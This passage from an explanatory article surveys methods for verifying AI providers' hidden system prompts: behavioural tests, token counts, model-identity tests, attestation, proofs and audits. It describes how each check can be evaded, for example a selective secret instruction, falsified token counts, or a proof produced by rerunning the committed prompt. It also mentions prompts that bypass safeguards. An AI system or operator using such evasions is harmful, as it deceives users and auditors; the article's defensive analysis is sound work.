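According to Kröger and Barkett, Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt could shift a model's answers enough for the test to detect. This sensitivity helps catch small edits, but the test could also reject a published prompt for trivial reasons, such as the company correcting a typo in it or the tester filling in the wrong date.

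The test can miss a longer edit if it concerns something the tester didn't ask about. For example, five questions about religion would probably not have revealed Grok's February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump.

Asking about everything weakens the test, because it averages all the answers together. Suppose an instruction changes the answers to only one of the *n* questions, and moves those answers by a distance δ. The overall average then moves by only δ/*n*. Random variation in the average is roughly σ/√(*nk*), where σ is the variation between single answers. The ratio of the two is:

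$$\frac{\delta / n}{\sigma / \sqrt{nk}} = \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

A tester who goes from five questions to 100, with only one of them relevant, needs about 20 times as many answers to each question to keep the same sensitivity. Separate tests on subjects where the company has something at stake, such as its owner, competitors or lawsuits, are more efficient.

### The same model with a different prompt

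The test only works if the tester can run the same model with a prompt of their choice. Developers can do this with Claude and Grok through the API, and with open models on their own computers. But a chat product also has settings, tools and added blocks. If any of these differ from the reference, the test will probably find a difference even if the published text is accurate.

A positive test on Claude chats with web search on would reveal nothing new, because Anthropic already acknowledges that those chats use versions of the prompt that it doesn't publish. With Grok and GPT-5, the reference itself may contain instructions that the tester didn't write, because xAI and OpenAI have put their own text in front of API requests.

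Kröger and Barkett's version of the test doesn't need a reference. They propose collecting a service's answers at regular intervals and comparing each new batch with an earlier one. This can show that something changed while the published prompt stayed the same, but not whether the published prompt was right to begin with. Anyone who had asked Grok's reply bot the same questions every few hours would probably have noticed the eleven instructions that xAI's software added on 7 July 2025.

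Even then, a change of model would have looked the same. Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 two days later, and that switch would also have triggered the test. Regular monitoring also adds up false alarms. At a threshold of 0.05, a service that never changes has a 5 per cent chance of failing each check. Over a year of weekly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 0.93$$

so a monitor needs a much stricter threshold, and with it more answers per check.

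### Counting tokens

Companies charge for API use by the token, so an API normally reports how many input tokens the model received. If the count is higher than the tester's own text accounts for, the input contained something else.

Suppose a company publishes a system prompt of 3,000 tokens. A tester asks a 20-token question, and the service reports 3,450 tokens of input:

$$3{,}450 - (3{,}000 + 20) = 430$$

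The unexplained 430 tokens are about 1,700 characters of text. A few may be markers that separate speakers' messages, and the rest could be the definition of a search tool or a list of forbidden subjects. The tester can't tell which from the count alone, but could find out how much text each feature adds by switching features on one at a time.

An exact match in token count is not conclusive, because a company could have replaced one instruction with another of the same length. But counting detects omissions well. The 91-character sentence that barely changed the overlap score in the earlier example would add about 23 tokens to the count.

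The tester also needs to know how many tokens their own text contains, which depends on the model's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. For a closed model, they can work this out by sending one request with a single copy of the published prompt and another with two copies. If the token count rises from 3,450 to 6,450, the prompt accounts for 3,000 tokens.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used token counts to look for inserted text on OpenRouter, the service that JustAsk also used. The researchers could match 127 of OpenRouter's 358 listings to a public tokenizer, and 75 open chat models remained after further checks. They sent each model four short messages, three times each, and compared the reported counts with those from the model's official template. They based their main result on the two more realistic messages.

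The study found that 44 per cent of the 75 listings deviated from the official template. Some of these counted fewer tokens than expected or gave a different number each time, so 44 per cent is not the share with hidden prompts. Only nine listings consistently counted extra tokens. Four of them had 25, 12, 7 and 6 extra tokens, and the other five had one each. One token is too short to hold a meaningful instruction, so those five are more likely to be the result of formatting differences.

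Even the 25 tokens, about the length of one sentence, may not be an instruction. They came from a listing for Llama-3.2-3B, and the official template for recent Llama models automatically adds two short lines with the date and the model's training cutoff. Wang and colleagues left these lines out of their count because providers may legitimately omit them. A provider that kept them would seem to have inserted text, and the two lines would account for most of the 25 tokens.

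Chat apps seldom show token counts, so the method usually can't be used where most people use these models. It is better suited to coding agents, where an unexplained excess over the tokens in a recorded request would suggest that the company's server added text. However, the provider reports the count and could leave out its own additions. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *IMMACULATE*, a proposal for auditing AI services, that users can't detect false token counts from the answers alone.

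### Which model is answering

The test of Levin and colleagues can't show whether a service is running a different prompt or a different model. Researchers have developed tests of model identity mainly to catch providers that sell access to one model but run a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each question to the service only once and to a trusted copy of the model many times.

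They give every answer a score. At each token, the trusted copy ranks all the possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the rank of the token that the answer used. An answer made up of the copy's first choices scores low. The service's answer then gets a position among the *m* answers from the trusted copy:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\left(\#\{s_{ij} < s_i\} + U_i \cdot \#\{s_{ij} = s_i\}\right)$$

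Here $s_i$ is the score of the service's answer to question *i*, the $s_{ij}$ are the scores of the trusted copy's answers, and $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service and the trusted copy run the same model, the position is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. If the service runs something else, the positions cluster in one part of the range. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the positions depart from an even spread.

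A dishonest provider can't easily recognise the test and switch to the right model, because the questions can be ordinary ones and each needs only one call. But the tester needs the probabilities behind the trusted copy's choices, which in practice means running a copy. Zhu and colleagues therefore limit the method to models that anyone can download. Nobody outside Anthropic can run a copy of Claude in this way.

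The method is also sensitive to prompts. Its null hypothesis is that the service behaves identically to the trusted copy, and one of the deviations Zhu and colleagues tested was a hidden prompt meant to disable a model's safeguards. Wang and colleagues measured how often a harmless prompt causes a false alarm. They compared five small models with and without a system message, changing nothing else. The message was a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions.

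| Test | What it compares | Wrongly reported a different model |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Characters in the answers | 10 of 15 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Ranks of the tokens in the answers | 8 of 15 |
| LLMmap, adapted by the researchers | Embeddings of the answers | 3 of 15 |
| AgentProv | Choice of tools | 1 of 15 |

A single space caused Model Equality Testing to fail three of the five models. This sensitivity would be useful for checking prompts if the test could also show what had changed.

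AgentProv can help distinguish a changed model from a changed prompt. It puts a model in 20 situations where several tools would do the same job, such as four ways of adding a meeting to a calendar, and records which tool it picks in 50 attempts at each. These preferences come from training, and a system prompt rarely changes them. If a test based on wording finds a difference and AgentProv doesn't, the likelier explanation is that the model is the same and the text around it has changed. On four real listings with between 1 and 7 extra tokens, AgentProv found no difference, while Model Equality Testing found one every time. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that only the surrounding text differed, because the providers don't disclose their configurations.

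For closed models, the researchers use the company's official API as the reference. This works for checking resellers, and all nine OpenAI models they tested through OpenRouter matched. It is much less useful for checking the company itself, which runs the reference.

### Having the server prove what it loaded

An operator could give outsiders direct evidence through attestation, in which a server's hardware signs a cryptographic statement of which software the server has loaded. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one chipmaker's version, explains that without attestation an operator could run a completely different program from the one it claimed, and the customer could not tell.

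The processor loads the software into an isolated area of memory and calculates a hash of it, a short code that changes if even one character of the input changes. It then signs the hash with a key rooted in the chip. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the value for the approved software. If the company published the software with the system prompt inside it, anyone could calculate the expected value. Removing one sentence from the prompt would barely change an overlap score, but it would change the hash completely.

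Evidence from attestation depends on the chip as well as the company. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which applies attestation to software that scores grant applications, notes that the strength of attestation depends on the hardware's design, up-to-date reference values, and trust in the chipmaker.

A company could keep the rest of its product secret. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes an agent that stays private while a public program, the guardrail, screens its inputs and outputs. Every reply comes with a new signed statement containing a hash of the question and the answer, so the user can check that the guardrail was running for that reply. Checking each reply would matter for a prompt too, because the instructions that xAI blamed in July 2025 were live for only 16 hours, and an attestation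 from the previous day would not have revealed them.

Simply replacing the guardrail with a published prompt would leave two gaps. First, the private part of the system could add instructions after the public part had finished, so the attested software would have to include every step until the model receives the text. Second, text can arrive while the software is running. If xAI had attested its published template for Grok, the hash would have been correct whatever the server put into `dynamic_prompt`. A complete scheme would also need to attest the run-time text or the rules that generate it.

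*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a simpler check for agents that work across several organisations. Just before the model runs, the software compares a hash of the system prompt with the hash of the approved version and refuses to continue if they differ. The check was tested in simulation. It runs in the same process as the agent and has no hardware signature, so an operator could change both the prompt and the approved hash. It could still protect a company from its own staff. It might have stopped the unauthorised edit to Grok in May 2025, provided the employee could not also change the approved version. It would have caught July's eleven instructions only if it had checked the assembled prompt and not just the file used to build it.

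### Proving the computation

Verifiable computation lets someone prove that they ran a program correctly without revealing its private inputs. Guo and colleagues apply it to AI services. The provider publishes a commitment to its model, a hash that it can't later match to a different model. During normal use, it also commits to the probabilities behind each token of its answers. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, receives an answer, then reveals who they are and demands a proof for that answer. The proof measures how far the recorded probabilities are from those the committed model would have produced.

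Because the provider can't know in advance which answers it will have to prove, a few audits are enough to deter cheating. Suppose a provider cheats on a tenth of its requests and the audit detects a dishonest answer only 1 per cent of the time. The number of audits needed for a 95 per cent chance of catching it is

$$N = \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1 - 0.1 \times 0.01)} \approx 3{,}000$$

which is tiny for a service with billions of requests a day. In tests on four open models, recording the probabilities reduced the service's speed by no more than about 1 per cent. Guo and colleagues say that the method needs no trusted hardware, but in their prototype the proofs come from a protected area of an Intel processor. A purely mathematical proof would remove the need to trust the chipmaker, at a much higher cost.

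IMMACULATE doesn't cover prompts. It targets providers that substitute a model, run it at lower precision or overstate the number of tokens. Its commitment is to the model's weights, so a company can run exactly those weights with an extra sentence in the prompt. The proof could include a commitment to the prompt too, but random auditing works less well against a selective instruction. If the server adds a sentence only when a user asks about a particular person, which happens once in 10,000 requests, an auditor would need to send about 30,000 random requests for a 95 per cent chance of triggering it at least once.

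*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a proof system that covers the system prompt. The provider publishes one code that commits it to the weights, the hidden prompts and the rules for choosing tokens. It can then prove that it used them for any given answer, and a customer can check the proof on an ordinary computer without learning the prompt's wording. The paper lists a substituted system prompt among the cheats that the commitment blocks directly. If the provider edits the prompt, it must publish a new code, so outsiders would know that something had changed. To learn the prompt's contents, they would still need the provider to reveal it and show that it matched the code.

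The scheme has a loophole for providers whose motive isn't to save money. A proof shows that the provider has a record of a valid computation, which need not be the one that produced the answer. A company could write an answer using a secret instruction, run the committed prompt over the finished text, and offer a proof of that second run. At the default settings, a proof can still pass when just under half of the tokens in an answer break the rule for choosing them, and a short secret instruction may change fewer than that. Song accepts that small changes to the output may go undetected once a provider has run the full computation. This is reasonable for catching providers that cut costs, but it is a serious weakness if the concern is a political instruction, since a company that cares about one might be willing to run the computation twice for each answer.

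The method is also far from ready for commercial use. Song, an independent researcher, needed 450 seconds on a graphics processor to generate a proof for an answer from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and tested larger models only with fewer checks.

### Giving an auditor the text

Someone who can read the prompt could avoid much of this difficulty. Lin and colleagues, whose audit relied on leaked copies, propose that developers submit their system prompts to independent auditors before release. The auditors would check them against common standards on issues such as manipulation, conflicts of interest and fairness. Prompts that passed could receive a public certificate, and developers whose prompts failed would get a report with advice on fixing the problems. The text would stay confidential, which Lin and colleagues consider partly legitimate because disclosing a prompt can help attackers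 and reveal product design.

Unlike outsiders examining a closed product, an auditor can read every sentence of the prompt and ask the company what a variable is for. But a review before release covers the text that the company submitted, and companies often change their prompts afterwards, sometimes overnight. An auditor would need to either approve every edit or have continuous access to the production system.

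Auditing and attestation would offset each other's weaknesses. The auditor could publish a hash of the approved prompt, and the company's servers could attest that they were running a prompt with that hash. The public would then know, without seeing the live prompt, that it was the one the auditor had read. They would still have to trust the auditor's judgement, and Lin and colleagues cite concerns that auditing often lacks clear, enforceable standards.

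### What the law asks for

Lin and colleagues call system prompts "effectively unregulated". They write that existing governance standards, including the EU's AI Act and a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, give no concrete guidance on what a system prompt should contain. This claim is about the content of prompts and is separate from any duty to disclose them.

Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI report their system prompts, but several still don't publish the prompts of their chatbots. A regulator who reads the reports may not be able to tell whether they match the live products. If a report contains the prompt as it stood when the company wrote the report, it will soon be out of date, and a single prompt per model would miss the separate versions for apps, bots and search.

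Lin and colleagues cite a Shanghai case in which a court sent two developers to prison for having "written and modified system prompts to bypass the ethical constraints" of an AI companion app. They read the ruling as placing legal responsibility on whoever controls the system prompt. That responsibility gives operators a reason to be careful about what they write, but it doesn't oblige them to show it to users. Records also matter, because a court deciding what a chatbot's instructions were on a particular day needs the full prompt from that day, including any text the software added.
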